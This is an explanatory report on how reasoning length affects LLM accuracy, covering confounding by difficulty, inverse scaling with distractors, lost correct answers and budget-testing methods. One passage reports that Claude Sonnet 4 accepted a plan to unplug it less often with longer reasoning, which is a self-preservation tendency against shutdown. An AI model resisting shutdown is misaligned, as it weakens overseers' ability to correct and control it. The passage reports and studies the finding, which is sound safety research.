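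They trained three small models by reinforcement learning, using length penalties of different strengths to get versions that typically wrote longer or shorter answers. The accuracy of single answers often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. However, the accuracy of the most common answer across repeated attempts generally kept improving with length, even where single-answer accuracy had levelled off or fallen.

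An invented question shows how both can happen at once:

| Answer | Share of short chains | Share of long chains |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 40% | 35% |
| One popular mistake | 45% | 15% |
| Other mistakes, none above 5% | 15% | 50% |

A user who asks once is slightly more likely to get the correct answer with short reasoning chains. But if the user asks many times and takes the most common answer, only long chains give the correct one.

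The formula for $A(N)$ does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. In the illustrative case, a chain of one step is right 35% of the time and a chain of 48 steps is right 37% of the time, but their mistakes are probably of different kinds. A model that answers in one step may make the same mistake every time, like the GPT-2 model that treated 3 − a as a − 3, so sampling several answers and taking the most common one would not correct it. A long chain can go wrong at any of its 48 steps and reach many different wrong answers, so taking the most common answer should remove most of these errors.

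To check whether the decline came from cutting answers off, Nohara and colleagues raised the limit for one model from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, and the pattern remained. On the 2025 AIME, however, the hardest of their mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving over the whole range of lengths, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. This is most likely because even their longest answers were too short for scatter to dominate.

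Each point on these curves is also a separately trained model, so a single model given different reasoning budgets might not follow the same curve. This makes the curves more directly useful to developers training a model to be brief than to an overseer setting a budget for an existing model.

### How far this resembles bias and variance

We can explain the gap in accuracy between single answers and the most common answer much as we explain why take-the-best can beat regression, by separating bias from variance. When the most common answer is wrong, the mistake is like bias because it remains however many answers we collect, while scatter among the answers is like variance because voting reduces it. Longer reasoning seems to reduce such mistakes but increase scatter, much as a more flexible statistical method lowers bias and raises variance.

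Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) argue in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* that short chains of reasoning underfit and long ones overfit. They derive an upper bound on expected error that is the sum of two terms. For a chain of length $L$, one term shrinks roughly as $1/L$ and the other grows roughly as $\sqrt{L \log L}$, so the bound is lowest at an intermediate length. They compare the growing term to variance and attribute it to reasoning that depends too closely on the details of a particular prompt.

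The argument has two weaknesses. First, an upper limit on error can have a minimum even if the error itself doesn't. Second, the derivation makes the randomness of the reasoning inversely proportional to its length, so long chains should vary less, but Nohara and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt became more scattered at the longest lengths. Gan and colleagues show that reinforcement learning leads to longer chains on harder tasks and shorter ones in more capable models, but the theory of accumulating errors also predicts this. A better test would be to reword the questions, because if long chains overfit, rewording should change their answers more than repeating the same question does.

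A more basic difference is the source of the errors. Regression suffered from variance caused by small samples, which more past cases would reduce. Long chains fail on competition problems because they contain more steps where an error can occur, so they need more reliable steps, a way to catch errors or a vote among several answers. The statistical account applies more directly to uncertain predictions, which none of these experiments on length tested.

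### Hard questions draw long answers

Most published curves simply sort a model's answers by length. This is misleading because models write more when a question is hard, and they are also wrong more often. Here is an invented set of 200 answers:

| Questions | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard | 3 of 10 right (30%) | 36 of 90 right (40%) |
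| All | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 46 of 100 right (46%) |

Long answers are ten points more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions. When the two groups of questions are combined, long answers are 38 points less accurate, because most of them are answers to hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that brevity and accuracy are "strongly correlated", but it averages lengths over collections of questions. That correlation alone doesn't show how accuracy would change if the model wrote less.

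Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted 450 answers from each of four reasoning models into ten equal groups by length. The answers were to 150 problems from MATH, so the groups again mixed easy and hard questions. These are the results for two of the models:

| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 100.0% |
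| 3 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| 7 | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% | 84.4% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long answer is a sign of difficulty for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Qwen3, whose curve they call essentially flat. The two models do differ sharply in the longest group, but Qwen3's accuracy fell by 31 points between the second group and the ninth before it recovered, so "essentially flat" is a poor description of its curve. With 45 answers per group, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and somewhat more if answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

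Zhai and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, which may also have affected the comparison. Some of DeepSeek-R1's longest answers, which averaged 4,525 words of mathematics, may have reached the limit before giving a final answer and so counted as wrong. The limit doesn't seem to have restricted Qwen3 in the same way, since its longest answers averaged 8,898 words.

### Comparing answers to the same question

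The simplest way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare answers to the same question. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then scored the shortest answer, a random one and the longest. These are the averages over three mathematics competitions:

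| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The researchers left out answers that ran past the token limit, so cut-off answers don't explain the gap. The longest answers did consistently poorly across models. It is less certain that the shortest answers beat randomly chosen ones, because each competition had only 30 problems. For R1-670B, the largest model, nearly all of the shortest answers' advantage came from one competition, where they scored 83.3% and random answers scored 68.2%. On the other two, the scores were within a percentage point of each other.

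Hassid and colleagues also show why the combined curves mislead. R1-32B wrote an average of 5,300 tokens on the third of questions it found easiest and 15,700 on the third it found hardest. On the mathematics problems, correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones within each difficulty group that had both kinds. But on the hardest third of a set of science questions, three of the four models wrote slightly more when they were right.

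Even a comparison of answers to the same question doesn't show how a smaller token budget would affect accuracy. A model that makes an early mistake may write a long answer because it backtracks and tries again, and cutting that answer short wouldn't correct the mistake. R1-32B's answers to the mathematics problems fit this explanation. The incorrect ones contained an average of 352 words or phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", compared with 95 in the correct ones.

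The correlation is still useful for choosing among answers. Hassid and colleagues started several answers in parallel, stopped the rest once three had finished reasoning, and took a vote among those three. On the mathematics problems, this consistently beat a vote among all the answers for the same total computation. An overseer can use this method without knowing why answers with shorter reasoning are better, but needs to know why before setting a limit on reasoning length.

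*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared long reasoning chains that R1-32B produced naturally with chains that the experimenters forced to be long. As length rose from 6,000–8,000 tokens to 12,000–16,000, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 47.3% in the natural chains and from 53.8% to 48.2% in the forced ones. The similar drops suggest that forcing didn't create the decline, but they don't prove that length caused it in the natural chains, because the model may write long chains mainly on hard questions.

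### Where length matters most

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, grouped questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. They measured how many standard deviations each answer's length was from the average length of correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and fell for shorter and longer answers. On easier questions accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, and on harder ones it stayed low.

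Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Length can make little difference to accuracy on a question that a model solves 97% of the time or almost never solves. The way He and colleagues measured length could also produce a peak by itself when a question has few correct answers. If there are only four, none of their lengths can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their average, but the length of a wrong answer can be any distance from it. Most answers at the extreme lengths will then be wrong, even if length has no effect on accuracy.

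The practical conclusion holds despite these objections. An overseer who averages over all questions will dilute the effect, because it can't appear on many of them. A budget based on that average may be wrong for the questions where the effect matters.

Average accuracy can also hide sudden jumps. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that a model tends to solve a question only if its chain of thought exceeds a certain number of tokens, which varies by question. Averaging over many questions gives a smooth curve with steadily shrinking gains, even though accuracy on each question tends to jump at its threshold. The stopping rule based on the price of the next thousand tokens is therefore safer for a budget shared by all the questions than for a single question.

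### Drawing a usable curve

To find out what a longer budget would do, the overseer has to set the budget independently of the question. The best way is to take a fixed set of questions from the model's actual work and run each one several times at every budget, in random order and in fresh conversations. Random order prevents an unnoticed change in the service from affecting only one budget.

The overseer should also check that the token budget controls the length of the reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which it did not. Qwen3-8B wrote 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256, and wrote less than generous budgets allowed. Its accuracy stayed between about 89% and 92% throughout. This flat curve doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

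If the control works imperfectly, the overseer should still compare answers by the budget they were assigned. Sorting them by the length the model actually wrote would bring back the influence of difficulty and wrong turns. The average effect of an extra token between a low and a high budget is roughly

$$\frac{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}{L_{\text{high}} - L_{\text{low}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy at each assigned budget and $L$ the average length the model wrote. If the higher budget raises accuracy from 55% to 58% and actual length from 2,500 to 5,500 tokens, the gain is one point per thousand tokens.

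A hard cut-off controls length better, but it can leave the model without a final answer. In one set of recorded solutions, *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared a strict 4,000-token limit with an advisory one. With the advisory limit, the accuracy of the majority answer was 55 points higher on the half of the questions with shorter solutions and 32 points higher on the other half. Much of a gap like this may come from unfinished answers. The overseer should therefore make the model give its best answer when it reaches the limit, and report separately how often it had to do so.

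More questions usually help more than more samples per question. If $Q$ is the number of questions, $r$ the number of answers to each at each budget, $p$ the accuracy and $\tau$ the amount by which the true effect varies from question to question, the standard error of the difference between two budgets is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{r}\right)}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions 20 times each at two reasoning lengths, with an accuracy of about 50%. If the true difference in accuracy between the lengths varies across questions with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 20 points, the standard error of the average difference is 2.5 points. Doubling the number of answers per question lowers it to 2.3 points, and doubling the number of questions lowers it to 1.8. With 20 answers per question, distinguishing a real difference of three points from chance at two standard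 errors takes about 290 questions.

The overseer should separate the results by difficulty, which can be estimated from a preliminary run. Using the same answers to sort the questions and to measure accuracy would put some questions in the wrong group by luck and distort the curves. Human labels of difficulty are also useful if the overseer will have only those when setting budgets. *When More Thinking Hurts* found that the best budget for MATH problems ranged from 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. The overseer should choose the budget on half of the questions and confirm it on the other half, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

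Here is what such a test might find, with invented numbers. The partly solvable questions are those that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time in the preliminary run:

| Budget (tokens) | Easy, one answer | Partly solvable, one answer | Partly solvable, most common of 20 | Hard, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96% | 38% | 41% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 55% | 63% | 6% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 58% | 72% | 9% |
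| 32,000 | 96% | 52% | 75% | 11% |

On the easy questions, whatever shortcut the model uses at 500 tokens is nearly as accurate as longer reasoning. For the partly solvable questions, suppose that 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent and the model uses its whole budget. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens then costs 6 cents per answer and adds three percentage points of accuracy, which is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than $2. Raising it again to 32,000 tokens would make a single answer less accurate. It would add three points to the accuracy of a vote among 20 answers, but this would cost another $4.80 and be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth more than $160.

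## Finding where longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. For example, a model that can correctly count two pieces of fruit gets the count wrong after more reasoning. Long chains of thought can fail on competition mathematics simply because they contain more steps that can go wrong, but that doesn't explain failures on such an easy task. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as a model gets more of something that usually helps, in this case computation. An overseer needs to know where this occurs, because a larger reasoning budget there uses more compute and makes answers worse.

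### Two ways to vary the length

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In one set of runs, they controlled the length of the reasoning by prompting most models to use all of a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and running OpenAI's models at their built-in low, medium and high settings. In the other set, they didn't mention length in the prompt. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared the accuracy of each rank.

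Ranking answers to the same question keeps difficulty constant, but an early mistake may still have made an answer long. So only the runs with set budgets show what a larger budget would do.

### Counting with distractors

In the simplest task, Gema and colleagues told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. They inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question. These were either statements about probability or snippets of Python code.

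With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on prompts with probability distractors, whether its reasoning budget was set or it chose its own length. With Python distractors and set budgets, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further on prompts with five probability distractors, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This happened only when R1 chose its own length, so it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the probability prompts with set budgets. On the Python prompts, it improved with more reasoning but remained less accurate than Opus 4.

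The chains of thought suggest that the errors arose because models picked up the distractors, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. That habit suits exam problems, which seldom include numbers the solver doesn't need, but it fails when the prompt is full of loosely related text, such as documents added by a search tool. Irrelevant text doesn't always have this effect, though. The same models stayed accurate with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added.

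Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern on more realistic tasks. They added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to questions from 11 existing tests. The misleading passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Longer answers were less accurate when the prompts contained distractors, but the results were mixed when they didn't. The models again chose how long their answers were, so some of the long answers may have come from attempts that had already gone wrong because of a distractor.

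### When the shortcut is a long chain of thought

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. In one, some of the people in a single room have a 50.7% chance of sharing a birthday, and the model has to give the number of rooms. The answer is 1. Models often noted that the question resembled the birthday paradox and then applied its complicated solution. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew.

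Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues attribute this to o3 being less likely to recognise the paradox and apply the memorised solution when more unrelated material surrounded it. The result works as a counterfactual test, since hiding the familiar feature changed the answer.

This is the same kind of shortcut as answering "switch" to anything that looks like the Monty Hall problem, except that it takes many tokens. The model skips reading the question in the last sentence. An overseer therefore can't assume that a long chain of thought is free of shortcuts, and cutting the token budget may sometimes remove one.

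### Predicting students' grades

The third task used real data about 500 students. Models received facts such as each student's hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level, and predicted the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. When Opus 4 answered without reasoning, it relied mostly on study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, physical activity and stress, and became less accurate.

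A simplified case shows why this is costly. Put grades, study hours and sleep on scales with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that sleep is unrelated to the other two. A prediction that gives study hours a weight of $a$ and sleep a weight of $b$ has an expected squared error of

$$1 - 2(0.73)\,a + a^2 + b^2$$

The best weights are $a = 0.73$ for study hours and $b = 0$ for sleep, which make the square root of the error 0.68. Weights of 0.4 each raise it to 0.86, about a quarter more, because the weight on study hours is too low and the weight on sleep adds noise. Taking the most common of several answers wouldn't help if every chain of thought changed the weights in the same way.

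The case only loosely resembles take-the-best, the rule that decides on a single good cue, because Opus 4 gave other facts some weight even without reasoning. More importantly, take-the-best can beat regression when a small sample makes the regression weights unreliable, but this prompt contained no sample to overfit. Opus 4 replaced a reasonable assumption about students with a plausible but worse one, which in statistical terms is closer to bias than to variance.

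The remedy also differs, because take-the-best improves predictions by ignoring information, while Opus 4 improved when it received more. Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt. With these examples, Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely at every reasoning budget, and in the chains of thought, models looked for the students most similar to the one in question. Of the nine models, only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. An overseer with records of past cases should therefore try adding some to the prompt before cutting the budget.

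Part of the effect probably came from telling the models to use every token. When the prompt said that the model didn't have to use its whole token budget, Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost less accuracy. R1's results need extra caution because it sometimes gave a student's ID number instead of a grade, and one such answer can outweigh hundreds of ordinary errors.

### Logic puzzles and the spread of results

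The last of the main tasks consisted of 200 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies. Here the two designs gave opposite results. Gema and colleagues counted a trend only if accuracy changed by more than two percentage points, or the typical error in grades by more than 0.05, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. By that standard, this is how many of the nine models got worse or better with longer reasoning:

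| Task | Set budgets: worse | Set budgets: better | Own length: worse | Own length: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, probability distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

On both counting tasks with set reasoning budgets, the only models that got worse were three from Anthropic. R1's puzzle results are uncertain because the paper describes them as a pronounced decline in one place and as flat or noisy in another.

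Gema and colleagues conclude that on the puzzles, models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length. In their shortest answers, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one hypothesis after another and questioned deductions they had already made. But a model that misreads a clue will run into contradictions and write more trying to resolve them, so the error may cause the extra length. When the models were given set budgets, a larger budget helped four of them and clearly harmed none, which supports this explanation. An overseer who saw only the results for self-chosen lengths might cut the budget for such puzzles and lose accuracy.

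The same paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4, when asked how it felt about a plan to unplug it, accepted the plan in 60% of its answers with short reasoning and 47% with long reasoning. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. These questions have no answer key, so Sonnet 4's drop isn't a loss of accuracy, but it does mean that a safety test result at one reasoning budget may not hold at another.

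### Reasoning past a correct answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used an early-answer test to look for the point where a chain of thought goes wrong, which comparing whole answers doesn't reveal. They split each chain into steps at its line breaks. Before the first step and after every later one, they cut the chain short, inserted a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer, and recorded what it wrote next. The first correct point is the earliest one at which this answer matches the answer key. If the full chain ends on a different answer, the model has lost a correct one.

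For five models that reason about images, the share of questions with a lost answer ranged from about 4% on an easy test to over 20% on a hard one. Two models that work with text lost answers even more often, both on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model and test | Accuracy with no reasoning | With full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct point | Correct answers lost |
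|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Full reasoning still did far better than none. On AIME, Qwen3 reached its first correct point after about 30 steps on average and wrote 373 steps in total. The last column is by definition the difference between the two columns before it, apart from rounding, so it is not separate evidence.

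The definition also counts lucky guesses. Imagine a model that knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses afresh at five points in its reasoning. It will hit the right option at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

but finish on it only 25% of the time. In about 51% of cases it would appear to have lost a correct answer that it never knew.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more losses on multiple-choice questions, where a random answer is more often right. Instead, they found losses on 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form questions. This is a good argument against pure guessing, but the free-form questions may also have been harder. A useful control would be to count how often a particular wrong answer appeared and then vanished. If that happened about as often as with right answers, the losses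 would only show that the models were switching between answers.

Other evidence is mixed. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier work in which models reached the right answer, then abandoned it while checking and followed a longer, incorrect path. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which such checking rarely changed the first answer.

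To see how models go from a correct answer to a wrong one, Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct point with the final answer in thousands of chains from the image tests. Models misread the picture on a second look or drew a conclusion that didn't follow more often than they made arithmetic errors, which were never the main cause. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

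Nobody can build a system that stops at the first correct point, because finding that point requires the answer key. A system that had the key wouldn't need to reason. The nearest practical rule is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for several steps, and Caldarella and colleagues tried this on the image models:

| Stop after | Accuracy | Average steps | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
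| The model finishes by itself | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| 5 unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| 2 unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule cut reasoning by half to two thirds and lowered accuracy by two to three points, which may be worthwhile by the standard of net value. But it didn't recover the correct answers that models lost by reasoning longer. A wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one, and stopping early can also prevent a model from returning to a correct answer it has abandoned.

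### Tasks where deliberation also hurts people

Psychologists have found tasks that people perform worse when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used six of these tasks to predict where a chain of thought would hurt language models' performance. The models they tested are now obsolete, but an overseer can still use the idea to choose which tasks to check.

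The prediction held on three tasks. In the first, the model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. In one comparison, GPT-4o got 94% right when it answered directly and 63% with a chain of thought. In the second, the model had to pick out a face from several pictures, and faces are hard to describe precisely in words. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought, five of them by a statistically significant amount, and GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%.

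The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature agreed with the label for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle had its own colour, so a model could find the label by looking up the colour in the earlier feedback. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to get every label right when it answered directly and 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, probably because it kept applying the 80% rule. As with the fake paradoxes, the model introduced the shortcut when it wrote out its reasoning and used the available information better when it answered directly.

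On the other three tasks, longer reasoning didn't reliably hurt models as it hurts people. People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts from memory, but a model has all the facts in its prompt, and a chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the closest choices from 50% to 62%. When models judged whether two statements contradict each other, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score on one set from 53% to 94% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

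Liu and colleagues expect longer reasoning to make a model's answers worse only when deliberation hurts people's performance and the reason for it applies to models too. The second condition is useful but loose, since anyone can explain away a failed prediction by finding some difference between people and models. Liu and colleagues concede that their changes to the last three tasks may have removed the effect.

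Later work on the same idea is limited. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4o generally learned artificial grammars more accurately than o3-mini, a reasoning model, but the two models differ in more than reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the idea to tests of unconscious social bias, which may depend on similar learned associations. Weakening those associations would be an improvement in the case of bias, but the study found important limits to the theory.

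Training can also reverse the effect. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) had a small Gemma 3 model judge whether a document supports a claim. Telling the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4. After training on examples of written reasoning, it scored 78.1, compared with 57.5 after training on the answers alone. A finding that reasoning hurts is therefore specific to the model and task tested, and may not hold for the model's next version.

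### Results from newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that larger reasoning budgets now rarely make the strongest models less accurate, though they often make no difference. In the preregistered main test of *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning on 66 tasks of scientific judgement, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. *CLASHarness* (2026) compared low and high effort in ten models operating a computer. Four improved significantly, by 2.3 to 7.0 percentage points, and five showed no significant change. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, by 10.5 points. At high effort, it failed 63 tasks that it had passed at low effort and passed none that it had failed. This may point to a mechanical cause, such as the limit of 20 steps per task, more than to poorer judgement.

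Deduction now looks like the safest use of longer reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could work out who stands in front of whom from long chains of statements. Low reasoning effort scored 20.6 points higher than no reasoning, and medium and high effort were nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 statements. At 2,048, high effort still scored 94% on the original wording but only 65% on an equivalent one. More reasoning let the model handle longer chains, but it was still unreliable beyond a certain length.

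The effect of longer reasoning is closer to zero on visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold and lifted accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't improve its accuracy. Further reasoning couldn't supply the evidence that the models had failed to get from the picture.

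Longer reasoning still makes answers worse on some questions that call for common sense or social understanding. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends but hurt on some questions involving wording tricks or everyday physics, where the first intuition was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer, and limiting its length improved results. That improvement is stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes failures than the correlation alone.

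None of these studies reran Gema and colleagues' counting or grade tasks, so the newest models may still be open to distraction. An overseer can check this directly by running the same questions with and without irrelevant text, at a low and a high budget. Suppose a model that counts the items in customers' orders gives these results:

| Prompt | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 96% | 97% |
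| Order inside a long email thread | 95% | 88% |

More reasoning raises the score by one point on clean orders and lowers it by seven on orders inside email threads, so the thread changes the effect of the larger reasoning budget by eight points. The overseer could lower the budget, but extracting the order from the thread first would remove the cause of the drop.

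## Judging whether a model fits its effort to the task

A model that writes more about a customer's order because the order appears inside an email thread is adding effort where it does harm. Calling a model's shortcuts adaptive therefore implies that the model uses them when they help and drops them otherwise, which is a stronger claim than that they usually work.

Suppose two solvers take a multiple-choice multiplication quiz in which the options for each question all end in different digits. Both pick the option whose last digit matches that of the product. The first solver checks that the endings differ before using this shortcut, and would multiply in full if they didn't. The second uses the shortcut whatever the options are. Both score 100%, and the shortcut is an efficient approximation for both, but only the first has adapted to the quiz, while the second was lucky that the shortcut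 worked. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to add questions on which the shortcut fails and see whether each solver changes its method.

### The variable attribution task

Hu and colleagues looked for such a change of method in their variable attribution task, the experiment with candidate variables and trial results. The task is like working with a panel of switches and a lamp. The lamp depends on only two of the switches, through a rule the solver knows, such as "both must be on". Each trial records the position of every switch and whether the lamp was on. The solver has to name the two switches.

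The solver can test the pairs one at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs. There are 3 pairs with three switches and 120 with sixteen. In the worst case, both strategies need a similar number of checks, but elimination also requires keeping track of the remaining pairs.

The experiment covered the ten logical rules that depend on both variables, with 3 to 16 candidates and up to five trials more than the minimum. There were five problems for each combination, or 3,000 in total. Hu and colleagues gave the problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, and to their ordinary counterparts.

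The models shifted from testing pairs to elimination as the number of candidates grew, and shifted slightly back when they had more trials. Under XOR (the lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is on) and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models almost never used elimination. The reasoning models were nearly always right under every rule. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation.

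### Whether the switch saves anything

Their explanation for the exceptions is that a trial can rule out many pairs under an "and" rule but few under XOR. A calculation gives a different picture. Suppose that 8 of 16 switches are on in a trial and that all 120 pairs are equally likely at the start:

| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp is on | Pairs left if it is off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
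| Exactly one switch on (XOR) | 64 | 56 | 60 |

On average, the XOR trial rules out more pairs, but the "and" rule makes bookkeeping easier. When the lamp is on under the "and" rule, the solver only has to remember which eight switches were on, whereas the pairs that survive several XOR trials are hard to track. Avoiding elimination may still be sensible under XOR, but the number of pairs ruled out doesn't explain why.

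More importantly, Hu and colleagues never compare the accuracy or length of the two strategies on the same problems. Switching strategies is resource-rational only if it saves tokens or prevents errors. An overseer could check this by telling a model to solve the same problems with each strategy. If elimination took fewer tokens than the other strategy with 16 candidates and more with 3, the models would be switching in the right direction.

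The measurements are also rough. Another language model labelled the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 checked answers. Random mistakes of this size would make a trend look weaker but wouldn't create one. If 14% of labels were wrong in each direction, a true rise in elimination from 10% to 90% would look like a rise from 21% to 79%. The trend would be in doubt only if the mistakes depended on the number of candidates, for example because the labelling model mislabelled long answers. The best statistical fit used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction. Its pseudo-R² was 0.16, where 0 means that these factors don't help to predict the strategy and a value close to 1 means that they predict it almost perfectly, so the choice also depended on much else.

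The shift in strategy is probably real, but it doesn't show that the models weigh effort when choosing a strategy. They may be copying a pattern from human writing, in which people who face many suspects tend to rule them out. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect the limits of the models' attention more than a deliberate allocation of effort.

### Training that charges for tokens

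Some developers do put a price on reasoning. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of thought according to

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}} - \gamma\,l$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer with and without the chain, $l$ is the chain's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the price of a token. Say the price is 0.001. A chain that raises the probability from 20% to 80% is worth writing if it takes fewer than about 1,390 tokens. One that raises it from 90% to 95% is worth only 54. Models trained this way learned to write shorter chains on easier problems and longer ones on harder problems.

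*When2Think* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to decide whether to reason. The model reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems in a standard mathematics test and over 70% of the hardest. A comparison model without this training wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest problems. Developers can therefore train a model to vary its effort, but an overseer can't assume that a given model does so.

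People's choices among heuristics are a useful benchmark for a model's. Jagadish and colleagues describe experiments in which people who knew the order of importance of several cues relied on a single one, as take-the-best does. People who knew only whether each cue counted for or against an option weighted the cues equally, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. A computer model trained on problems written by a language model reproduced all three patterns, but it was trained separately for each situation. The training process adapted the strategy to the situation, which doesn't guarantee that a single model will recognise which of the three situations it is in.

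### Human time and model tokens

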